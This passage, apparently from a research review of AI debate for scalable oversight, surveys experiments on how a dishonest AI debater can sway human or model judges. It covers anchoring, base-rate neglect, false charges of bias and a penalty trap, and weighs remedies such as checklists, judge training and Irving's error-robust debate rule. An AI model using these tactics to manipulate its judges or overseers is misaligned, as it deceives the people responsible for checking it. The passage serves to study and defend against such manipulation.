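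Judges who named the right side were also no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). Half of the manipulations favored the culprit, so a judge who discounts the manipulated side will gain in some debates and lose in others. If dishonest debaters used most of the exploits, discounting that side would improve verdicts. Judges who said they were already more familiar with the manipulation were just as likely to follow it as those who were less familiar (odds ratio 1.00, interval 0.87 to 1.14).

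The judges' explanations suggest that relying on physical evidence might help. Those who relied mainly on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. But the judgments based on physical evidence came mostly from two of the easier stories, so the choice of evidence may not account for the difference.

### An exploit that nobody answers

Liu and colleagues wrote new speeches only for the manipulating side and reused its opponent's speeches from the unmanipulated debate, so the opponent never named the manipulation or adapted to it. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of unanswered manipulation. A rebuttal that named the bias might shrink that effect, or it might backfire by making the accuser look evasive.

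The anchoring also differed from asking "above or below 90%?" In one example given to the AI debaters, a debater treats a missed first deadline as the central issue and weighs every later improvement against it. This relies on emphasis and contains no number, so an opponent could not tell the judge which way an estimate had moved. No debate was designed around a base rate or a conjunction. Of the seven fallacies, the closest was hasty generalization, in which a debater infers a general pattern from a single incident.

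Before recruiting human judges, Liu and colleagues showed the manipulated debates to six language models. They rewrote any debate that moved no model toward the manipulated side or moved any model away from it, so the human judges saw only manipulations that had already worked on at least one model. In the anchoring debates that passed, the models chose the culprit in 38 of 48 verdicts when the culprit's accuser used anchoring, and in 12 of 48 when the other debater did. The screening guaranteed a difference in that direction, so the size of the difference does not show how easily anchoring sways models in general.

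GPT-5.4 changed its verdict in 23 of the 64 manipulated debates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 4 of the same 64. Each model judged each debate once, so some of the changes may be noise. Still, someone choosing an AI judge could run this kind of comparison beforehand.

### When the judge already trusts an answer

The detective judges had no reason to trust one debater over the other, but in practice a person supervising an AI system may know that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people in that position. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online.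 Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants with the research questions got 73% right and those without got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote that every point they looked up agreed with it, so they accepted it.

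Confidence rose even though all the participants knew that GPT-4 made mistakes. Knowing this may still have made them somewhat more careful, but the study had no group without that information for comparison. The research questions did not reliably lead people to the errors. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that on average only 39% of the questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. An honest debater who only names a bias gives the judge even less to look for. But Recchia and colleagues tested neither a bias-naming rebuttal nor a full debate, and GPT-4 had to criticize its own answer instead of an opponent's.

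Their preliminary experiment came closer to debate. The 192 participants could chat with GPT-3.5, an older model, before answering, and half of them also read one argument for each of the two answers, with no rebuttals.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| People who chatted with it | 69% |
| People who chatted with it and read both arguments | 73% |

The people who only chatted did significantly worse than GPT-3.5 alone. Those who also read the arguments did not do significantly worse than the model, but they did no better either. Accepting all of GPT-3.5's answers, including the wrong ones, would have worked as well as anything the participants did.

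### Taking the rebuttals away

Naming a bias in a rebuttal can only help if judges use rebuttals. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the rebuttals from AI debates and found no measurable change in the judges' performance. In these debates, one model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution and nobody criticizes it.

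In tests of five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges, adding a critic improved the judge's performance in three pairs, by roughly 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. In those three, it also cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 points. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

The critic's opening speech replies to the proposed solution, and the rebuttals that Elasky and colleagues removed were replies to the opening speeches. Their result suggests that one good criticism provides most of the benefit, which would favor an honest debater who names and corrects an exploit at once over one who keeps arguing about it. But they did not ask anyone to manipulate the judge. If a dishonest debater introduces an exploit in its opening speech, the honest debater may be able to answer it only in rebuttal.

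The results also depended on how the judge used the criticism. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, judges only summarized the critic's disagreement, and they checked the solutions much less often than they had without a critic. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern holds more widely, "my opponent neglects the base rate" will help a judge who then looks for a base rate, but may do harm if the judge only notes that the debaters disagree. This is a particular problem for a charge of anchoring, which is hard to check.

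In other recent experiments, the benefit of debate also depended on the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after reading either an AI debate or advice from a single AI consultant. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after debates and fell by 1.3% after advice from the consultant. Language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

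*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also recorded what judges believed before the debate, so a judge who already knew the answer doesn't count as a success for debate. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068). Neither experiment separately measures the effect of replies that name a bias.

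### How strongly anchors pull language models

Experiments on a single prompt can measure the effect of a number more precisely than a debate can. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 language models on 100 questions. For 60 of them, they first had the model compare an anchor with the answer, for instance by asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. They repeated each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and calculated

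anchor index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In the linear model from earlier sections, this index is the pull w. Subtracting the low-anchor estimate J from the high-anchor one cancels the unaided estimate E and leaves w times the distance between the anchors. Experiments on people typically find an index of 0.4 to 0.6. For the other 40 questions, the models read an irrelevant remark, such as that a slot machine had stopped on 114, and then estimated a quantity such as the weight of a pelican.

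| Model | Anchor index | Questions that clearly showed anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 22.0% |

The last column covers both kinds of question. The two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had the lowest shares, but they were also among the most capable, so the low shares may not be due to the reasoning.

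Anchoring also occurs when models must pick from a list of answers. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four small models 100 questions with nine possible answers each, after a remark about a slot machine that included a number. They compared each prompt with one in which a string of X's replaced the number. In one version of Qwen2.5-7B, a low number moved the expected answer down by 14% of the range of options, and a high number moved it up by 20%. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were 6% and 2%. The expected answer weights each option by the model's probability of choosing it, so it can move even when the model's first choice stays the same. A debate judge with only two options might change its verdict less often.

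Owusu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which models resisted anchors when they were confident in a wrong answer but remained susceptible when they had low confidence in a right one. If judges behave the same way, an honest debater cannot assume that a judge leaning toward the truth is safe from an anchor.

### Prompts meant to reduce anchoring

Huang and colleagues tried several remedies on two of the smaller models. The table gives the share of questions that clearly showed anchoring.

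| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| A prompt to "think carefully and cautiously about the question" | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Background knowledge, without the answer | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| A second turn to improve the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Extra training on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| Setting a standard for the answer first, then answering | 24.7% | 40.8% |

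No remedy eliminated anchoring. The last remedy, which makes the model reason in two phases, helped most where the model had compared the anchor with the answer. It cut the share of these questions showing anchoring from 38.3% to 19.0% in Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% in Qwen. It did not help after irrelevant remarks, where Qwen's share rose from 35% to 50%.

Llama scored much worse with background knowledge, but this is weak evidence against substantive rebuttals. Most of the increase came from questions with irrelevant remarks, for which Huang and colleagues measured how far the answer changed in either direction, so the higher figure does not show that Llama moved toward the anchor. The background knowledge also did not give an answer, whereas a substantive rebuttal such as "16 of the 114 flagged companies" completes the calculation.

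None of these prompts told the model that a particular number might be influencing it. An instruction to ignore the anchor comes closer to naming the bias. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites experiments by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models remained anchored when given such an instruction and when they reasoned step by step.

More detailed prompts may help models resist biases in general. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found that they gave biased answers 17.8% to 57.3% of the time on average. More detailed prompts improved resistance by up to 14.9% in most cases. But a prompt can be detailed without naming a bias, so this is weak evidence on whether warnings help.

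### More reasoning and restated numbers

The two-phase prompt suggests that a judge model should reason more. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with seven models from four families, comparing each reasoning model with a similar one that did not reason, or with the same model when its reasoning was off. The models answered 30 questions about management decisions, five for each of six biases, by choosing a point on a scale. Each question had a neutral version and one with a manipulation such as an anchor. With n points on the scale, the score was

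bias = (average answer with the manipulation − average answer without it) / (n − 1)

with the sign arranged so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people.

All seven models showed anchoring, with an average score of 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. Across the six biases, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than their counterparts in every family, though the overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.157). Bias did not reliably fall as the models reasoned for longer.

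Kraishan also measured the models' reasoning in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens per answer under each of the three limits Kraishan set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 with a limit of 8,192. The experiment therefore does not show what much longer reasoning would do.

In the final condition, Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered anchoring on all five anchoring questions and in five of the seven models, but only by 0.015 on average, which is about 9% of the original effect, or less than a sixth of a step on an 11-point scale. With five questions, the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

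Huang and colleagues, however, found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning tended to mention the anchor less often when the model was less anchored. A strong anchor could cause both the mentions and the shift in the model's answers, so this does not mean that mentioning the number does harm. But it is a reason to test whether a rebuttal that repeats the opponent's 90% weakens its influence or keeps the number in the judge's reasoning.

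The two sets of results on reasoning conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues asked models to estimate facts, and changed what they reasoned about by making them set a standard before answering. Kraishan asked models to make choices on a scale, and changed how much they reasoned. A judge model may benefit from working through a suitable method even if it gains nothing from extra unguided time.

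Kraishan also found that five of the six biases leaned, on average, in the opposite direction from the human pattern. Only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. Framing is the bias that makes people respond differently to the same choice when it is described as a gain or as a loss. If a debater warns a model about a human bias that the model has in reverse, and the model corrects as a person should, the correction will make its error larger.

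### Base rates and conjunctions

Older studies found that language models made errors in probability. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 neglected base rates and made conjunction errors about as often as people do, and a 2022 experiment in which step-by-step reasoning reduced errors in probability but didn't eliminate them. Later models have done better on conjunctions. Jhang cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments broke the conjunction rule, compared with 58.5% of people's.

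When a problem supplies all the figures, a model judge may only need to be told to calculate. Jhang gave models base-rate problems and found that having them break the calculation into short steps brought their error close to the minimum. Asking them to give several estimates and weight each one worked less well, and the weights alone raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Jhang also warns that near-perfect arithmetic does not make a model immune to misleading context. Jhang's problems always stated the base rate, but a dishonest debater would leave it out, so the honest debater would have to supply it.

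*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a method that avoids some of the argument over which base rate is right. In its scenario, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Researchers ask the model in three successive prompts how likely each arrangement is, how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, and what it concludes from new evidence. They can put the first two answers into Bayes' rule and compare the result with the model's conclusion. An honest debater could make the same comparison for a judge, though the judge's own figures may be wrong.

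Tests of conjunction errors have a different weakness because models may already know the famous examples. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gave models the original Linda question word for word, so a model that answered correctly may have been recalling the answer from its training text. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed the question so that the familiar answer became wrong. The new version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the movement. The second option is now certain, and neither option is a conjunction. Yet OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, produced a solution that the paper presents as an example of "reasoning delirium".

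A dishonest debater could exploit this kind of confusion by accusing an honest argument of the conjunction error when the argument merely resembles a well-known example. A judge model that recognizes the example but doesn't check the logic might reject a correct argument. Newer models may no longer fail on this question, but researchers can test them the same way by mixing false accusations with true ones.

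### A warning in the prompt and a warning from an opponent

In the experiments on prompts, the warning comes from the user, whose instructions developers train models to follow, whereas in a debate it comes from a debater who wants to win. A judge could therefore heed a prompt but dismiss a rebuttal. But a rebuttal could also succeed where a vague prompt like "think carefully" fails, because it can be as specific as "the 90% is not evidence, and only 2% of such companies cheat".

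The researchers' instructions in these experiments were also never deliberately false, and no opponent replied to them. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), which tested models on probability problems with counterintuitive answers, gives some idea of the effect of bad advice. Models that reasoned explicitly were generally more robust, but misleading suggestions made even strong models less accurate. Wrong arguments written by other models seemed especially persuasive, perhaps because they resemble correct ones in style and structure. A dishonest AI debater would have the same advantage before an AI judge, and could use it both to defend an exploit and to make a false charge of bias.

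The closest comparison would give a judge model the same sentence, for example "the 90% is an anchor", as an instruction in some debates and as an opponent's accusation in others. Some of the accusations would have to be false, and the accused debater would need a turn to reply. If the sentence worked only as an instruction, results from prompts would not carry over to debate, and whoever runs the debate might do better to give the warning themselves than to leave it to the honest debater.

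## Rebuttals and debate rules that make the judge re-estimate

An honest debater can give the judge a task that sends them back to the evidence, such as "think of two reasons why 90% is too high", instead of naming the bias. Whoever runs the debate can also write such tasks into the rules, so that the judge doesn't have to take them from a debater who wants to win.

### Reasons why the number is wrong

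*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) tested this approach, called considering the opposite, on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. A researcher posing as a customer brought in a ten-year-old Opel, told some experts it should sell for about 2,800 marks and others about 5,000, and asked whether that was too high or too low. Half the experts then estimated the car's value. Before giving their estimates, the other half heard that a friend of the customer had called the price too high (or too low), and had to give reasons against the customer's price.

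| | Estimate after 5,000 marks | Estimate after 2,800 marks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 3,563 | 2,520 | 1,043 |
| Reasons against the price | 3,130 | 2,783 | 347 |

In the linear model, giving reasons lowered the pull of the anchor from 0.47 to 0.16. Each average comes from only 15 people, but the reduction was statistically significant, unlike the effect of Wilson and colleagues' warnings. The friend's remark may explain part of the reduction, because it gave the experts a second opinion as well as a task. An honest debater who asks for reasons would also give the judge both.

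This task spares the judge from having to work out how far to adjust an estimate, which is the hardest step in correcting for an anchor. Mussweiler and colleagues expected the task to counteract selective recall, but FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* reports that a key result behind that explanation failed to replicate. The task may still work, but it is harder to predict when.

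Later tests have found smaller benefits. Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, gave 1,221 British public employees and managers two questions with a high or low anchor. Before answering, some had to write two reasons why the anchor was too high or too low.

| Question | Gap between high and low anchors | Gap after giving two reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Days allowed for answering a citizen's email | 20.0 | 13.8 |
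| An employee's performance rating out of 100 | 18.6 | 9.8 |

They cite an earlier experiment in which educating public employees about bias did not overcome anchoring. The comparison suggests that giving people a task works better than naming the bias, although the two experiments differed in other ways. They also warn against asking for too many reasons, because people who run out may decide that the anchor was right. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024), considering the opposite lowered people's stated chance of reusing a supplier with a high past score from 73.5% to 68.2%, but left some of their ratings unchanged.

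Of these questions, only the one about the car's value had anything like a correct answer, so the experiments mostly show weaker anchoring rather than better estimates. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways the method could work without improving anyone's reasoning. People may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and move toward the middle. A judge at 70% who moves halfway to 50% ends up at 60%, which is closer to Tarrow's 14% but still gives the wrong verdict. The same adjustment would move a judge from a correct 14% to 32%.

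A dishonest debater can set the same task. In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues gave 31 students an anchor of 20% or 80%, then asked how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next German election and how likely an opposition leader was to become a candidate. Some students listed three reasons for each outcome, some listed three against, and some listed none. Estimates were about 0.97 standard deviations higher after reasons for than after reasons against. The difference between the two anchors was 0.65 standard deviations. The groups were small, but listing reasons apparently moved estimates at least as much as the anchors did, in whichever direction the researchers chose.

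Asking the judge to think of two reasons why Tarrow might have cheated could raise an estimate of 14% that was already correct. A rule that the judge must list two reasons for each side would stop either debater from choosing which way the estimate moves, but it might also correct the bias much less. Listing reasons suits anchoring better than base-rate neglect, because a judge who doesn't know how rare fraud is can't list its rarity as a reason.

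### Writing down an estimate first

To help the judge correct for an anchor, organizers could ask the judge to write down an estimate before either debater mentions a number. If the judge writes 30% and later reaches 45%, the evidence has to justify the 15-point rise. But evidence is supposed to change the judge's estimate, so the written record cannot show how much of the rise came from evidence and how much from an anchor.

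The recorded number can also become an anchor itself. Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019), in *Variations on anchoring*, found that people's own estimate pulls their next estimate on the same scale. Suppose the judge writes 20%, the evidence then supports 60%, and the first number has a pull of 0.3. The judge ends at

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

and gives the wrong verdict without any help from a dishonest debater.

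A judge asked to record an estimate on an unfamiliar subject, such as fraud among trucking companies, might just write 50%. The dishonest debater can then say, "You began at 50%, and the program flags cheats eight times as often as honest companies." By Bayes' rule, that gives a flagged company an 89% chance of fraud. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats a guess made in ignorance as the base rate. The honest debater has to explain that the 50% described the judge's uncertainty about the debate, while the 2% base rate came from counting companies.

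People who can't give a number may still be able to give a rough category. *Guiding Jurors' Damage Award Decisions*, by Hans, Reed and colleagues, reports three experiments in which more than 1,000 mock jurors awarded damages for concussions. Without guidance, the jurors could tell mild injuries from severe ones and awarded more for the severe ones. When the plaintiff's lawyer offered numerical guidance, awards for severe injuries varied less from juror to juror, but awards overall did not track severity any better.

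A debate judge could likewise begin by recording "rare", "about even" or "very likely". But someone must then decide what percentage "rare" stands for, and the numbers on that scale may act as anchors. Organizers are better placed to choose them than either debater. Alternatively, both debaters could present their evidence, and the judge could record an estimate before either debater states an overall probability. This gives the judge something to base the estimate on, but the evidence may also contain numbers, such as the program's 80% catch rate.

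### Questioning the evidence or the expert

When an opponent justifies a number, an honest debater can question how the opponent got it or instead attack the opponent as biased, as lawyers do when they suggest an expert witness will say anything for money. A mock-jury experiment tested the effect of adding questions about the evidence to such attacks.

In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) put 192 students into 32 juries to decide whether workplace chemicals had caused a man's cancer. Each side's expert described a rat study. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other lacked all three. In every trial, lawyers questioned both experts' credentials, fees and history of testifying for one side. In half the trials, the cross-examination also exposed the flaws in the weak study.

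After deliberating, jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6.

| Expert | Attacks on the experts only | Attacks, plus flaws in the weak study |
|---|---|---|
| With the sound study | 4.76 | 5.07 |
| With the weak study | 4.36 | 3.52 |
| Difference | 0.40 | 1.55 |

The jurors who heard about the flaws distinguished better between the experts, trusting the weak one less without losing trust in the other. They also became more confident in the verdict that the sound study supported. The size of that increase is less clear, because the group averages differed by only about 1 point on a 22-point scale, while the researchers' statistical model estimated a difference of about 4 points.

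Deliberation made these jurors' individual verdicts more accurate. Among jurors who heard only the attacks, those who least enjoyed hard thinking became slightly less accurate, though that result just missed statistical significance.

Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the sound study supported. Juries were more likely to do so if a larger share of their comments concerned the experts' credentials, pay and manner. Salerno and colleagues suggest that such remarks helped jurors who already had the right answer persuade the others. But about 80% of all comments about the experts concerned the research, and with only 32 juries, this association was borderline (p = 0.048, with a 95% interval that includes zero).

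Attacks on the source may therefore help a debater with the right answer win, but they do not help a judge tell which answer is right. Salerno and colleagues gave both experts similar credentials and fees, so the attacks contained no information about which study was sound, and a dishonest debater could use them just as well. Organizers who want several judges can avoid the complication by having them vote without discussing the case first.

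Questions about evidence, such as "Which companies did you count to get one in five?", suit base-rate neglect and precise but unexplained numbers. They use up the honest debater's turns, and the judge has to understand why the answer matters. Every juror in the experiment heard the personal attacks, so it doesn't show how well questions about the evidence work without them. Nobody criticized the sound study's methods, so the experiment also doesn't show whether jurors can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. That distinction matters because a dishonest debater can find trivial flaws in almost any honest calculation.

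### Training the judge beforehand

Judges could also learn to avoid these errors before the debate. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested a half-hour video and an hour-long computer game in two experiments, each covering three biases. One experiment included anchoring and representativeness, the habit of judging how probable something is by how typical it seems. That habit causes many conjunction errors and much base-rate neglect.

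Both the video and the game named the biases, gave examples and taught ways to avoid them, such as considering other anchors and base rates. Players also made decisions, learned how biased their choices had been, and practiced. The game taught the conjunction rule as well.

| Training | Reduction in bias straight afterwards | Reduction 2 to 3 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | At least 32% | At least 24% |
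| Video | At least 19% | At least 19% |

People also improved on types of problem the training didn't cover. The feedback and practice may explain the game's larger effect, but the game also lasted twice as long as the video. Even the video did more than name a bias, so these results don't show that naming a bias would help by itself.

In a debate, the judge may get no reminder to use the training. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether training carries over without one. In their study, 290 business students in Paris played a game about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The students also decided, in one of their ordinary courses, whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. Some did this before the game and some after. The problem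 was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and the data showed that the team should withdraw. Nobody told the students that the game and the problem were connected.

Among untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of trained students. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 24. The rate among trained students was 56.8% for those who had played up to 11 days earlier and 63.2% for those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there was no clear sign that the effect faded.

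The students signed up for their own training times, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. The result held when the researchers adjusted for grades and other measures, and when they compared only students trained within a few days of the exercise. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* (2024) cautions that the result comes from a single field experiment, but takes it as evidence against overcorrection because trained students chose the better option more often.

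That inference is weak, because the better option was always the cautious one. Trained students were also less confident in their choices. If the game had merely made them more hesitant, more of them would have withdrawn from the race anyway. A fairer test would add a case in which the evidence favored racing. The experiment also did not involve anchoring, base rates or an opponent.

Training takes each judge up to about an hour, and a dishonest debater can appeal to it by saying, "You have learned to consider the opposite, so consider that Tarrow is guilty." Debaters trained against such judges may also discover exploits that the training doesn't cover.

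A checklist is cheaper and gives the judge a reminder at the moment of decision. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who study how trial judges make decisions, have proposed checklists for them. One for debate judges might ask:

- Where did each number come from?
- Has either debater given a base rate, and for which group?
- Would a simpler version of this story answer the question just as well?
- What would the estimate be without the most vivid detail?

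The judge answers the same list of questions about both debaters, so nobody has to make an accusation. With the list, the judge can catch omissions such as a missing base rate fairly easily, but cannot work out how far an anchor has moved an estimate. A dishonest debater who knows the list can also prepare for it, for example by answering the second question with a base rate from a convenient group. Once the judge has ticked off that question, they may look less closely at the group.

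### Irving's rule for errors in unknown places

The measures so far all try to improve the judge. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, instead proposes debates that still work when the judge makes some mistakes. Irving treats the judge as an oracle, a source that answers each question put to it. A debate stands in for a much longer computation that would consult this oracle many times and that nobody can afford to run in full. The oracle's answers may be wrong, and nobody knows where, but Irving assumes a limit on how often:

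P(the judge is wrong about a question drawn from μ) ≤ ε

Here μ describes how often each question comes up, and ε is a small fraction, such as 1%.

In the proposed debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob also chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ, and he can replace the judge's answer to any marked question with any other answer. When both play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument would succeed despite any set of errors of that size.

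Suppose Alice defends "Tarrow probably did not cheat", and her calculation depends on the judge's answer about the base rate. If Bob can mark that question, Alice needs a second argument that doesn't use it, perhaps from the company's audits. A true statement with only one supporting argument can therefore lose. A dishonest Bob can exploit this by overruling correct answers, although the limit stops him from overruling all of them.

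A rule covering every possible question is too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it whether it would reject each question. Organizers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it does not reject too many. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate begins.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Dai also gave an example in which the oracle says whether computer programs will ever stop running. The programs relevant to any case are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overrule every useful answer and stay within the limit. Unless Alice could prove the answer without the oracle, she would probably lose even when she was right.

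Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would help in estimating ε. Failing that, researchers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε based on usefulness rather than safety. Irving did not address the example of the programs.

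### An error that affects most probability questions

Dai's example applies to base-rate neglect as well. The share of all questions that judges get wrong because of it is

share of questions that need a base rate × error rate on those questions

Suppose judges get 60% of such questions wrong, and ε is 1%.

| Where the questions come from | Questions that need a base rate | All questions wrong through neglect |
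|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 1% | 0.6% |
| Debates about risk | 50% | 30% |

If μ describes everyday questions, the judge's errors stay within the limit as long as other kinds of error are rare. But Bob can then mark every question that needs a base rate, and Alice must win without them. If μ describes the questions that come up in debates about risk, the judge makes 30 times as many errors as the assumption allows. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally face from those debaters steer toward, and warns that debaters could concentrate on the small fraction that judges get wrong.

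The rule is meant for errors in unknown places, and Irving hopes that other methods can deal with errors whose location is known. Base-rate neglect and conjunction errors are mostly in known places, because researchers know which questions provoke them. A debate can avoid those questions. Instead of estimating how likely fraud is after a flag, the judge can use natural frequencies, estimating how many of 1,000 comparable companies cheat and how many of the cheating and honest companies the program flags, and leave the division to a calculator. The debaters can still dispute which companies are comparable, so a dishonest debater would concentrate on that.

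Anchoring doesn't fit the model as well, because the error depends on what the judge has just read as well as on the question. In another comment, Roger Dearnaley objected that tired or rushed people make mostly random mistakes, while manipulated people may make predictable mistakes in one direction. One way to avoid these predictable mistakes would be to ask a second judge the same question after showing them the evidence but not the 90%. This requires another judge for each question. Someone also has to decide which numbers are evidence and which are only anchors, and a dishonest debater would argue that the 90% is evidence and the 14% is the anchor.

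### Penalties for charges that fail

Organizers could apply Irving's limit to charges of bias by allowing each debater only one or two. They could also penalize charges that the judge rejects. Suppose a successful charge raises a debater's chance of winning by a gain g, and a failed one lowers it by a penalty c. If the judge upholds the charge with probability q, it is worth making when

q × g > (1 − q) × c

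The penalty should be high enough to discourage false charges but not so high that it discourages true ones. With g set at 20 percentage points and invented figures for how often judges uphold true and false charges, the range of suitable penalties is as follows.

| Charge | True charges upheld | False charges upheld | Penalties that deter only false charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction error, with both probabilities in the transcript | 80% | 5% | 1 to 80 points |
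| Base-rate neglect | 70% | 30% | 9 to 47 points |
| Anchoring | 50% | 50% | None |

A penalty for false charges works best for conjunction errors, because the judge can check the charge. If judges can only guess whether a charge of anchoring is true, any penalty large enough to stop false charges will also stop true ones. An honest debater facing an anchor would then do better to ask for reasons against the number or supply the missing calculation, because neither risks a penalty.

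A dishonest debater can also trap the honest one by stating 87.3% without a source, waiting for the honest debater to call the figure unsupported, and then producing a calculation so that the honest debater incurs the penalty. The organizers could prevent this by requiring debaters to give the source of a number when they first state it.
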